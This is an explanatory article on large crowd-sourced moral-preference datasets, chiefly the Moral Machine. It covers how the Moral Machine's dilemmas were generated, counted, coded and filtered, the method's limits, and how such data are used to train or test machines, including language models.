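# Large crowd-sourced datasets of moral preferences: how they are built, analysed and used in machine ethics

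## What is a moral-preference dataset, and why collect so many answers?

A moral-preference dataset is a collection of people's choices or verdicts on described moral situations, which researchers analyse or use to train or test a machine. The largest comes from the Moral Machine, a website that has gathered about 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a fatal crash. Other datasets cover everyday conduct, such as lying to a neighbour or refusing to lend money to a brother. Psychologists were collecting such answers on a small scale well before computer scientists took an interest in them.

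That interest comes from machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave when their actions can help or harm people, and of how to build machines that behave that way. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with the conduct of people who use computers.

Anyone building such a machine has no agreed specification of right and wrong to program from. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, call this arguably the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and they propose to get round it by aggregating people's opinions on ethical dilemmas. Their approach requires opinions in a form that a computer can process.

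### The trolley problem as a survey question

Many of the dilemmas in these surveys derive from the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot described a runaway trolley, or tram, that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a later variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. The problem is to explain why most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man, when both actions sacrifice one life to save five.

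Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, gave three reasons for studying such artificial cases rather than real controversies like abortion or euthanasia. First, respondents have no history with the case and no attachment to anyone in it. Second, researchers can change one feature and keep the rest the same. Third, philosophers have based principles on their own reactions to these cases, so researchers can use a survey to check whether a wider public shares those reactions.

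Their results show why it matters to alter one feature at a time. Among visitors to their website, 89 percent judged it permissible for a passenger to turn a train away from five people and towards one, but only 11 percent judged it permissible to shove a heavy man in front of the train. Shoving differs from turning the train in several ways: it involves physical contact, introduces a new threat instead of redirecting an old one, and uses the man's body as the means of saving the others. So Hauser and colleagues wrote another pair of stories in which the agent throws a switch both times and only the role of the harm changes. In this pair, 56 percent approved when the harm to one person was the means of saving five, and 72 percent approved when it was a foreseen side effect, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 78. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2016)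 offers a partial explanation of the larger gap, arguing that disapproval is strong when the agent both intends the harm as a means and inflicts it with the force of his own muscles, as in pushing.

Trolley cases also suit forced-choice questions, which allow only the listed options and exclude answers such as "neither" or "treat them equally". Hauser and colleagues asked whether an act was permissible, yes or no. The Moral Machine asks respondents to click on one of two outcomes, each of which spares one group and kills the other. Such questions appeal to researchers who want millions of answers mainly because the answers are quick to give and easy to count. However, the data don't distinguish respondents with a firm conviction from those who would rather have tossed a coin.

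### From student questionnaires to a viral website

Early surveys were small, and most respondents were students. Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students a questionnaire built around two dilemmas. The students' answers depended most on whether the potential victims were human, whether they were Nazis and whether they were relatives. The number of lives at stake mattered less, and the difference between acting and doing nothing had only a weak influence. O'Neill et al. (1998), in *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions*, found that Taiwanese students answered much as respondents in several American samples had.

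Hauser and colleagues took the method online with the Moral Sense Test, the website their percentages come from. Between September 2003 and January 2004, about 5,000 volunteers from 120 countries answered the dilemmas in their study, though the site was in English and most volunteers came from English-speaking countries. Each volunteer saw four of the 19 scenarios.

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), the direct forerunner of the Moral Machine, applied the trolley problem to self-driving cars. It reports six online surveys, each of 182 to 451 United States residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid 25 cents. In the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, respondents imagined riding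 with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimise casualties. Both questions concern the same kind of crash, and a dataset with answers to only one of them would give a lopsided picture of what these people wanted.

A typical survey can handle only one or two attributes (features that vary across scenarios, such as age) at a time. It might ask whether people would spare many rather than few, or the young rather than the old. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (*Nature*, 2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain that they wanted far more answers because combining a dozen such preferences produces millions of possible scenarios. If each of two groups can take either of two values on twelve attributes, there are 4,096 possible groups and nearly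 17 million ways to set one against another. The Moral Machine's own set of scenarios comes to about 26 million. Researchers don't need an answer to every scenario, but the answers have to be spread widely enough across them that an analyst studying age can average out everything else.

Comparing countries requires even more answers, because each country needs its own sample. According to *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), the most diverse earlier dataset covered 19 countries, and in six of them typically only 59 people answered each trolley scenario. If separate groups of 59 people answer two scenarios, their approval rates must differ by about 15 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance. Researchers have been interested in a smaller difference, between the ordinary side-track case and a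 version in which the side track loops back, so that the one worker's body stops the trolley. Among the 2020 paper's 70,000 respondents, average approval was 81 percent for the ordinary case and 72 percent for the loop. Detecting that nine-point difference reliably within a country takes far more than 59 people per scenario.

Recruiting representative samples in some 200 countries for a design with nine attributes was not feasible, so the Moral Machine's designers relied on volunteers and built a site that people would want to share with friends. According to Awad and Dsouza's *Inside the Moral Machine*, the designers modelled it on personality quizzes and meant it only as a companion survey to a paper by Bonnefon and colleagues, which *Science* published on the day the site launched in June 2016. The site crashed under the traffic after thirty minutes, but within 18 months it had collected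 40 million decisions. A sample that large reduces random error but does not correct the bias that comes from who chose to take part.

### Three kinds of data

The Moral Machine supplies structured dilemmas with coded attributes. In an invented example, the brakes of a driverless car fail. If it goes straight on, it kills two old men who are crossing against the light; if it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its passenger, a girl. A respondent chooses the swerve. The dataset records this as a row of codes: two characters against one, old against young, male against female, pedestrians against passenger, crossing illegally, and the respondent's choice. A program varies the attributes at random, so an analyst with enough rows can estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

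A second kind consists of short descriptions of conduct that annotators, people paid to label text, have rated. Suppose five annotators read "I told my neighbour I had fed her cat, although I had forgotten," and four mark it as wrong and one as not wrong. The dataset may keep the whole split or only the majority's verdict. The record doesn't code the lie, the neighbour and the cat as separate attributes, so the verdict applies to the sentence as a whole. The advantage is that the sentences can be about anything. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, whose more than 130,000 examples cover household chores, jobs, promises and much else.

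The third kind of dataset consists of forum posts and readers' verdicts on them. For example, a woman might write five paragraphs about her refusal to let her brother bring a new girlfriend to her wedding, and ask whether she was in the wrong. Of 200 readers who reply, 130 might side with her, 40 with her brother, and 30 might say that both behaved badly. The best-known source is r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit community where readers give their verdicts in standard abbreviations. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on 2,939 of its posts from early 2025, lists five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault, no one is at fault, or the reader needs more information. A two-way forced choice rules out answers like the last three. The posts describe conflicts that their writers present as real, in far more detail than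 survey items do. However, each post gives only one party's account, and researchers can't control which details that party leaves out.

### Guiding a machine and testing one

Researchers use these datasets in two different ways. One is to guide or train a machine. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model of people's preferences to 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people from the Moral Machine, then used it to choose among the outcomes open to a car in a dilemma. They say their work began when they realised that data gathered to understand people could also be used to automate decisions. The Commonsense Norm Bank, a large corpus of judgments about everyday situations, serves the same purpose. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it as a "textbook" of everyday ethics for AI research.

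The other use is to test an existing machine by giving it the scenarios and comparing its answers with people's. Hendrycks and colleagues intended ETHICS to "measure, but not load" ethical knowledge, and they judged it too small to instil such knowledge soundly. The Moral Machine is now used for testing too. According to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave its scenarios to 52 language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and found that larger models came closer to the aggregate human preferences.

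The two uses call for different data. Clear cases are convenient for a test, and Hendrycks and colleagues threw out scenarios on which their annotators disagreed, but a machine that has to act will meet unclear cases too. If the respondents share a prejudice, a machine that learns from their answers may act on it, while a machine that is only tested on them will lose marks for not sharing it.

### What people prefer and what is right

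That last possibility depends on the distinction between descriptive and normative claims. A survey can establish the descriptive claim that most respondents would spare the child. However many people answer, it can't establish the normative claim that the car ought to spare the child without a further premise about why their preference should count. Greene divides the trolley problem in the same way, into the descriptive problem of explaining why people approve of trading one life for several in some cases but not in others, and the normative problem of saying when they ought to approve.

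He thinks the two are related. Once psychologists know which features of a case influence people's moral judgments, we can ask whether those features should matter. His example is personal force. People object more to pushing a man than to using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, but hardly anyone asked for moral advice would say that the answer depends on whether there is a switch. A finding like this gives people a reason to distrust some of the judgments in a dataset, but only if they already think that pushing the man and using the switch are morally alike.

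Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, ask what policymakers should do with the Moral Machine's results. They quote the philosopher John Harris, who called settling who lives and who dies by sampling preferences "outrageous in the extreme". They agree with Harris to a point. A preference for saving members of one's own ethnic group should carry no weight however many people hold it, and many views that were once almost universal now look like prejudice. But they still think the data are useful. Moral theories give conflicting answers to trolley cases, and most rest in part on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who can also be biased. In a democracy, public support is also some reason in favour of a policy. They conclude that public attitudes should enter a process of deliberation, where they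 must be reconciled with ethical principles and may be overruled.

Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, wrote in *Nature* that policymakers should not take its data as the "final word" on what societies prefer, and need not follow public opinion in any case. For example, respondents strongly favoured sparing the young, whereas a German government commission had ruled out any distinction by age. The team advised any government that sides with the commission to be ready to explain itself when a car kills a child. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they rejected the idea that "what is popular is always right" and said that nobody should hand the preferences to engineers to code into cars.

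Awad and Dsouza likewise insisted that they were not prescribing the data for training real vehicles and only wanted to start a conversation. Yet both also worked with Noothigattu and colleagues on a voting system that learns from the same data how a car should choose. These positions do not strictly conflict, since the system is a research prototype, and its designers intend it only for cases where every technical means of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the choice. But they also call their approach "quite practical", which goes well beyond starting a conversation.

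## How were the Moral Machine's dilemmas generated and answered?

A program assembles each Moral Machine dilemma at random, within limits that the designers set so that nearly every scenario tests one chosen preference. In one example from Awad and colleagues' *Nature* paper, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The respondent sees a picture of each outcome under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one.

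This scenario fits the rules that Awad and colleagues' Supplementary Information gives for testing preferences about age. The program draws three pairs of characters, each with a younger and an older member of the same sex. It puts the younger members in one group and the older ones in the other. It then chooses at random which group is in the car, which group dies if the car does nothing, and what the traffic light shows.

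### Twenty characters, sorted into pairs

The program selects from 20 characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Six of the nine attributes concern these characters. For each of the six except number, the program draws one to five pairs of characters, with repeats allowed, and puts one member of each pair in each group, so the two groups are the same size.

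| Attribute | Who can face whom | Published count of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Species | A dog or cat against any of the 18 humans | 193,038 |
| Social value | A homeless person or criminal against a man, a woman or anyone of high social value (pregnant woman, executive, doctor); a man or woman against anyone of high social value | 58,547 |
| Gender | Each of seven female characters against her male counterpart | 791 |
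| Age | A child against an adult, a child against an elderly person, or an adult against an elderly person, always of the same sex | 461 |
| Fitness | A large person against an ordinary adult, a large person against an athlete, or an ordinary adult against an athlete, always of the same sex | 461 |
| Number | A group against an identical group with one to four extra characters | 1,168,629 |

In a gender scenario, a female doctor always faces a male doctor and a girl always faces a boy, so the characters differ only in gender. Age and fitness scenarios hold gender constant in the same way. The rules for species and social value are looser. A cat may face an elderly man or a female athlete, and a homeless person may face a pregnant woman, so an analyst needs many scenarios to average out the other differences. Averaging can't remove all of them, since three of the five characters of high social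 value are women and one of those is pregnant. For a cleaner measure of status, Awad and colleagues concentrate on executives and homeless people in their *Nature* analysis. They add that "social value" refers to how people commonly see these characters, and that they don't endorse valuing some humans above others.

"Young" and "fit" are relative terms in these dilemmas. A man belongs to the younger group when the alternative is an elderly man, and to the older group when it is a boy. A measured preference for sparing the young thus combines a preference for children over adults with a preference for adults over the elderly. The baby in the stroller does not appear in the age scenarios.

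In scenarios that vary the number of characters, the program draws one to four characters, puts a copy of each in both groups, and then adds at least one more to one group, for a total of at most five. The larger group always contains a match for everyone in the smaller one, so respondents never have to choose between, for example, four criminals and one doctor in these scenarios. The extra characters can be any of the 20, including pets, so sparing "more characters" may only mean sparing an additional cat.

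### From 791 gender scenarios to 26 million

The gender count shows how the arithmetic works. Picture five places, each of which can hold any of the seven female–male pairs or stay empty. That gives eight options for each place. The order of the places doesn't matter and an option can recur, so the number of arrangements is the number of ways to choose five items from eight with repetition. The standard formula turns this into 12 choose 5:

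(12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 792

One of the 792 arrangements leaves all five places empty. Without it, 791 remain.

Age and fitness each have six possible pairs instead of seven, which gives 461 scenarios each (11 choose 5, minus 1). Species has far more scenarios because any group of pets can face any group of humans of the same size. With five on each side, there are 6 possible groups of pets and 26,334 of humans, which makes 158,004 combinations before counting smaller groups.

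The six counts sum to 1,421,927. Each of these scenarios can then take 18 forms, because the program also varies three attributes of the situation:

- **Stay or swerve.** Either group can be the one that dies if the car does nothing, so there are two versions.
- **Passengers or pedestrians.** Either group can be in the car while the other crosses the road, or both can be pedestrians on different lanes, so there are three versions.
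- **Legal or illegal crossing.** There may be no signal at all, or a given group of pedestrians may be crossing on green or on red, which again makes three versions. If both groups are pedestrians and there are signals, one group has a green light and the other a red one.

Multiplying 1,421,927 by 2 × 3 × 3 gives 25,594,686, the "approximately 26 million" of the *Nature* paper.

That total is slightly too high. The formula for number includes 53,129 arrangements in which one of the groups is empty, which the program never produces because it always starts with at least one matched character. The formula for social value counts some scenarios more than once. For example, it counts a criminal and a man facing a male doctor and a male executive twice, because the criminal could have been paired with either the doctor or the executive. Without these errors, the total is about 24 million. The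 difference does not affect the results, which did not require every scenario to appear.

Researchers still use the Moral Machine's nine attributes to generate scenarios for testing language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 such scenarios.

### Pairings that the designers ruled out

Awad and colleagues restricted which groups could be paired because some combinations make no sense on a road. They concede that the analysis would be simplest if any group could face any other in any circumstances.

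Passengers never have a legal status, because only pedestrians can choose to cross on red. The two outcomes cannot both result from staying on course, since doing nothing can lead to only one outcome. The designers also excluded dilemmas in which the car must swerve one way or the other, because they wanted doing nothing always to be possible. They admit that this reason is less compelling. With both cases excluded, every dilemma is a choice between staying on course and swerving.

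The dilemmas also never make users choose between two groups of passengers. That would require a second self-driving car, and what one car should do might then depend on what the other did. The designers left this problem to later work.

The designers also restricted which characters could face each other. For most of the period, the program set women only against men, pets only against humans and older characters only against younger ones. The rule is unavoidable for number, because a group can only be larger in comparison with a smaller one. The designers defend it for age by arguing that "young" can simply mean the younger of the two groups. But they accept that nothing justifies it for gender and species, since a car could easily endanger two groups of men, or two dogs. Late in the project they added a small proportion of scenarios in which similar groups face each other, for every character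 attribute except number. They kept these out of the main results, so the reported preference for sparing women comes only from scenarios that set women against men.

### A session of thirteen dilemmas

Respondents answer 13 scenarios per session. Each session includes two scenarios for each of the six character attributes and one completely random scenario, and the program shuffles the order.

Every attribute gets two places in a session, so each received roughly 6 million of the 39.61 million decisions, however many scenarios it has. There are 14,238 gender scenarios, counting all 18 forms, so each received more than 400 answers on average. There are about 20 million number scenarios, so fewer than a third of them can have appeared even once. An analyst can use these data to estimate the average preference for saving more characters, but can't look up answers to most of the individual dilemmas.

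The wholly random scenario can have one to five characters on each side, in any combination. It might set a baby against an elderly man, or a dog against a cat, pairings that never occur in the other twelve scenarios. Twenty characters can form 53,129 groups of one to five, which makes about 2.8 billion pairs of groups. The Supplementary Information gives 14.1 billion, but its formula yields that figure only for 24 characters. Analysts can use these random scenarios to compare individual characters when one of them stands alone.

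Each dilemma appears as a drawing of a road with small icons for the characters, and a skull marks those who will die. A "see description" button opens a written list of the characters, their fate and any signal. The designers hid this text by default to spare respondents the reading, but without it a respondent may not recognise a particular icon as a doctor or a criminal. Respondents who opened the description showed stronger preferences on average than those who didn't, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign that their main results may understate the true preferences. But people who open a description may already hold firmer views, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations because respondents chose for themselves whether to read it.

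The program randomly chooses which outcome appears on the left, so that a habit of clicking on one side doesn't favour either group. Respondents see both outcomes together on a computer, but on a phone they see one at a time, with smaller icons, and toggle between them before choosing. Some preferences differed slightly in strength between the two devices, but none differed in direction. After each choice, a short animation delays the next scenario to give respondents a moment to clear their minds.

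At the end, a results page shows respondents the character they spared most often and the one they sacrificed most often. Nine sliders compare the weight they gave each attribute with the average of previous users. Respondents can then share the page, start another session, or withdraw their answers from the research.

From October 2016, respondents could also fill in a survey, which the program offered at random either before or after the results page. It asked about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. It also let people state directly how much each of the nine attributes mattered to them, though the *Nature* paper doesn't analyse those statements. *Moral Machine*, Awad's master's thesis (2017), lists another question, on how far respondents believed that their decisions would be used to program self-driving cars. The answers would help show how seriously people took the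 task, but the *Nature* paper leaves them out too.

The site estimates people's locations from their IP addresses, the numbers that identify their devices' internet connections, so it can assign them to countries without the survey. A Brazilian who plays in a hotel in Tokyo therefore counts as a respondent in Japan.

The site was at first only in English, but between November 2016 and March 2017 the team added Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. For each language, two bilingual native speakers translated the text and then translated it back into English as a check. The translations brought in people who couldn't read English, and the team also expected more accurate judgments from those who read it as a second language.

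### How the site reached millions of people

The data in the *Nature* paper run from the launch on 23 June 2016 to 20 December 2017. About 2.3 million respondents made 39.61 million decisions, an average of 17 each, or a little more than one session. They completed 2.86 million sessions, which supplied about 37 million decisions, or about 94 percent of the total, so dropping out halfway was not a major source of lost answers.

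The respondents came from 233 countries and territories, a count that includes places such as Guernsey and Réunion, which are not sovereign states. Only 130 of these had at least 100 respondents, the minimum that Awad and colleagues set for comparing countries. The analysis uses 2.3 million respondents, but other counts of users are higher. Awad's thesis mentions around 3 million by May 2017, and Knight Science Journalism (2018) reported more than 4 million in its coverage of a seminar that Awad gave.

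None of these people were paid. At the 25 cents per respondent that Bonnefon and colleagues had paid in their surveys, 2.3 million respondents would have cost $575,000. Awad explains in his thesis that the designers thought people would take part without pay if the site was short, easy to start and visually engaging, and if it offered a "personality mirror" by showing users how they compared with others. The results page showed this comparison and was easy to share, so each person who finished a session could bring in others.

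Much of the traffic arrived in bursts. The first came on launch day, when the server crashed. According to Awad and Dsouza, the largest came in early October 2016, when the site twice reached the front page of Reddit. Later bursts followed international news reports and videos of popular YouTubers working through the dilemmas. Links also circulated widely on Japanese Twitter and the Russian social network VK, helped by sharing buttons the team had built in the local languages. By May 2017 the site had collected over 30 million decisions, about three-quarters of the eventual total.

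This kind of growth made the scale possible but gave the designers little control over who visited and when. In the first months, the site was available only in English and had no survey for visitors to fill in. A popular video could bring in many people of similar age and interests, so the mix of visitors was not one that a sampling plan would have produced.

The public discussion gives some idea of how people answered. Many Redditors tried to reduce the dilemmas to a rule, such as minimising harm or letting passengers bear the risk. One said that the car should never change its track. The YouTubers often formulated a rule and then found that it didn't work for the next scenario. Awad and colleagues let respondents answer as simply or as thoroughly as they liked, so the dataset mixes choices by people who weighed every attribute with choices by people who always kept the car going straight.

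### What the scenarios leave out

Every scenario in the main part of the site ends in certain death for one group and survival for the other. The designers used icons for injury and for an unknown fate only in a separate section where visitors could create their own dilemmas. The scenarios also leave no uncertainty about who the characters are, such as whether one is a child or an executive. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. Adding an attribute for the probability of death with just three levels would have tripled the number of scenarios.

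The Moral Machine presents all-or-nothing dilemmas, whereas real driving is mostly a matter of risk. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes a car travelling between a truck and a cyclist. The more room it gives one, the closer it comes to the other, and over millions of miles these small adjustments determine who dies. Suppose ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives, but they distribute the remaining 20 deaths differently. Moral Machine users never choose between programs like these. The platform's creators regard its dilemmas as a starting point for studying this statistical problem, and they argue that realistic crashes would involve too many factors to isolate the effect of each.

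They also left out, on purpose, any option to slow down and stop safely, because respondents would then have escaped the hard choice.

Finally, all the characters are strangers. The MIT Media Lab's *Moral Machine* page describes the respondent as "an outside observer", and no scenario includes the respondent's own child or spouse. Awad and colleagues defend the omission by saying that their earlier work had found no strong effect of such relationships on moral preferences. That defence covers judgments about what a car should do, but not what people would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents preferred to buy a car that protects its passengers when they imagined a relative on board.

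## How is an answer recorded, and which answers are thrown out?

The Moral Machine team published its data as a file with two rows for every scenario a respondent answered, one for each outcome. *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) stores chatbots' answers in the same format and repeats the team's explanation of all 41 columns. Twenty columns record how many characters of each type are in an outcome, and the other 21 describe the situation, the respondent's session and the choice.

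### One dilemma as two rows

Take an invented scenario. A man and a woman are crossing on red in front of a self-driving car that carries an elderly man and an elderly woman. If the car stays on course, it kills the two pedestrians. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its passengers. A respondent chooses the swerve. These are the most important entries:

| ResponseID | Intervention | Barrier | CrossingSignal | AttributeLevel | Man | Woman | OldMan | OldWoman | Saved |
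|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k7Qm | 0 | 0 | 2 | Young | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| k7Qm | 1 | 1 | 0 | Old | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shared ResponseID joins the two rows. "Intervention" is 0 for the group that dies if the car stays on course and 1 for the group that dies if it swerves, so, despite its name, it describes the dilemma rather than the respondent's choice. "Barrier" is 1 for passengers and 0 for pedestrians. "CrossingSignal" is 0 where there is no signal, 1 for green and 2 for red.

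The "Saved" variable records the respondent's choice, with a 1 for the group they spared. The site's own database uses the opposite coding, because respondents click on the outcome they want, and the picture they click shows the people who will die. An analyst who thought "Saved" marked the clicked picture would reverse every preference in the data.

Other columns give the scenario's place in the session (1 to 13), the respondent's country and device, which side of the screen the outcome appeared on, and whether the respondent opened the written description. The UserID comes from a browser fingerprint, a combination of settings that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Someone who plays on both a phone and a laptop will probably get two IDs, and pupils who use the same school computer may share one. If the team used this column to count its 2.3 million respondents, it counted browsers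 rather than people.

### From two rows to one

For many purposes an analyst wants one row per scenario, and can build it by matching the ResponseIDs:

| ResponseID | Dies if the car stays | Dies if the car swerves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k7Qm | Man and woman, pedestrians crossing on red | Elderly man and elderly woman, passengers | Swerve |

This works only if both rows are still in the file. If an analyst deletes every row in which pedestrians cross on red, the first row of the example disappears, leaving only the row for the two elderly passengers whom the respondent did not save. That row still implies that the respondent saved a younger pair of pedestrians, but it does not show whether those pedestrians were adults or children, or that they were breaking the law. In a file of complete pairs, exactly half the rows have a 1 under "Saved", whatever people prefer, and deletions of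 this kind also upset that balance.

The team warns that some rows in its file may have no partner because it did some early filtering by outcome. It is safer to match the rows first and then filter whole scenarios.

Later users have compressed the record further, and each method loses information. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) subtracts one row from the other. In the example, the first row minus the second gives +1 for the man and the woman and −1 for each elderly person. Characters who appear on both sides cancel out, so five men against four look the same as two men against one. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) records only whether the first outcome has "less", "same" or "more" of each attribute, and merges some characters into broader groups, such as "person", which covers all humans. The entry for "person"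 in the example would be "same", since two people would die in either outcome.

Noothigattu and colleagues, who built the voting system for cars, described each outcome by 22 features: the 20 character counts, whether the group is in the car, and whether it is crossing legally. No feature records whether the car stays on course or swerves, so a model trained on them can't learn a preference for staying on course, however strongly people hold it.

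### What counts as young, or as high in status

The labels in "AttributeLevel" are relative to the other group in the dilemma. The man and woman in the example count as "Young" only because the other group is elderly. In the *Nature* results, the young group's chance of being spared is 49 percentage points higher than the old group's, but some of those "young" groups contain no children. To isolate the preference for children, an analyst has to use the character columns to select the scenarios in which a boy or girl appears.

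To measure social status more cleanly, Awad and colleagues similarly excluded every social-value scenario that contained a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal. A doctor is useful to others as well as high in status, and a criminal may seem to deserve less protection. The remaining characters are homeless people, executives, and ordinary men and women. Ordinary men and women count as high in status when compared with a homeless person and low when compared with an executive.

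If the program chose group sizes and pairs evenly, this filter removes about nine-tenths of the social-value scenarios, leaving some 600,000 decisions out of 6 million. The original rules allow 24 pairs of characters in these scenarios, and only 8 of them avoid the excluded characters. A scenario with one pair therefore has a one-in-three chance of being kept, but a scenario with five pairs is kept only if all five are acceptable, which happens about once in 243 times. Awad and colleagues report that the result is similar when the excluded scenarios are put back.

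A third coding decision was needed because, in the site's early days, the team forgot to store which attribute a scenario was meant to test. It later wrote code to infer the attribute from the characters, but this code can mistake a completely random scenario for, say, an age scenario. A second column, "ScenarioTypeStrict", has the correct type but is empty for early scenarios. The team says it filtered on both columns whenever it selected scenarios by type, which, taken literally, would exclude all the early scenarios.

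### Which answers the team left out

The main analysis excludes answers that took longer than 30 minutes. These made up 33,838 of 39.6 million answers, fewer than one in a thousand. Awad and colleagues say that they chose the cutoff arbitrarily, after collecting the data, and that a longer or shorter one makes no real difference. Choosing an exclusion rule after seeing the data can be a serious fault, since it lets researchers pick the rule that gives the result they like. Here the choice could barely affect the global results, because even if all 33,838 answers had gone the same way, deleting them would move an average by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

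Two other rules apply only to parts of the analysis. Analyses involving age exclude respondents who gave an age below 15 or above 75, but their choices still count in the worldwide averages. Comparisons between countries include only the 130 with at least 100 respondents, a minimum that Awad and colleagues call a rule of thumb. With 17 decisions per person and two of every 13 scenarios testing each character attribute, 100 respondents provide about 260 decisions between, for example, women and men. The share of decisions that spare the women is then uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way, and somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The largest national sample has 448,125 respondents, so its uncertainty is negligible by comparison.

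Respondents could also withdraw their own answers, and did so for 43,979 of the 2.86 million completed sessions.

The *Nature* paper gives 39.6 million decisions as its total but 35.2 million as the sample for its main chart of preferences, and these rules don't fully explain the difference of 4.4 million. Leaving out the completely random scenario in each session would account for about 3 million, the withdrawn sessions for up to 570,000, and the slow answers for 34,000. The remaining decisions, roughly three-quarters of a million, may include early scenarios without a stored type and scenarios that set similar groups against each other, which the team kept out of its main results. The status filter can't be part of the explanation, because it alone would remove more than 5 million decisions. The team presumably selected the scenarios for each attribute from the 35.2 million.

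About 586,000 survey respondents gave demographic information, but the analysis of how preferences vary with personal characteristics uses 492,921. That analysis includes age, education, gender, income, politics and religion at once, so it would have to exclude anyone who skipped one of those questions, such as the one on income. This probably explains most of the gap.

### The same analysis on three sets of answers

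Awad and colleagues recognised that some people have more influence than others on their full dataset. A visitor who finished ten sessions contributes 130 decisions, while one who quit after the second scenario contributes two. Repeat players had also seen the results page, and someone who learned there that they had mostly sacrificed old women may have tried to be fairer in the next session. The team therefore also ran its analysis on two smaller sets.

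One dataset contains only the first session that each respondent completed. Each person counts equally, with 13 decisions, all made before they had seen their results. But the dataset excludes people who never finished a session, and they may differ from those who did. For example, people who found the dilemmas distasteful might be more likely to leave early.

The other set contains only the sessions after which respondents took the survey. The team needs it to compare men with women or conservatives with progressives. Its weakness is that these people volunteered twice, first for the dilemmas and then for the survey, so they may be more patient or more interested in the subject than other visitors.

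All nine preferences had the same direction and the same order of strength in all three sets, with small differences in size. This is good evidence that repeat players and dropouts did not produce the main results. It is weaker evidence against other problems, because the three sets overlap and everyone in them chose to visit the same website. If a tenth of visitors clicked at random, for example, they could weaken the preferences by similar amounts in all three sets, and comparing the sets would not expose the problem.

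### Careless and joking answers

Researchers who run online surveys usually include questions to catch such people. An attention check is an instruction to select a particular answer, which catches respondents who don't read it. Other questions ask about things that are rarely true, such as belonging to a gang, and someone who says yes to several is probably joking or not reading. Researchers may also ask for a written answer, or use reCAPTCHA, software meant to distinguish human visitors from automated programs.

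Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, showed how bad unscreened data can be. They gave Mechanical Turk workers political questionnaires that included both statements of a view and statements of its opposite. People who agree with one kind should tend to disagree with the other, but in a June 2020 sample without special vetting, people who agreed with one tended to agree with both. The expected pattern returned when the researchers recruited only workers vetted by CloudResearch, a company that checks participants, and was stronger still in another vetted sample a year later.

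Rivera and colleagues still removed 43 of 306 people (14 percent) from the first vetted sample as unreliable, and 22 of 300 (7 percent) from the second. Twenty-nine of the 43 had failed at least two attention checks, and only two had claimed several unlikely things about themselves. This may suggest that inattention is a bigger problem than joking, but Rivera and colleagues note that researchers find the two hard to tell apart.

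The Moral Machine had no attention checks among its dilemmas, as all 13 in a session were real, and Awad and colleagues list no exclusions for joking or automated answers. They also set no minimum time, so a respondent who clicked through a session at one second per dilemma counts in full. Other researchers can't easily remove such people. According to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), the site recorded how many seconds each answer took, but the published file has no column for it. Even with these times, a conventional cutoff might not catch them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of choices between patients, discarded answers whose times were more than two standard deviations from the average. A few very slow answers can make the standard deviation so large that the lower cutoff falls below zero seconds, and the rule then removes only slow answers.

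The error rates from Mechanical Turk also don't apply directly to Moral Machine. Paid workers earn more per hour if they hurry. Moral Machine visitors had no such incentive, but Awad and Dsouza describe many of them as fans of YouTubers who had played it, and an audience like that may enjoy making a perverse choice more than a considered one.

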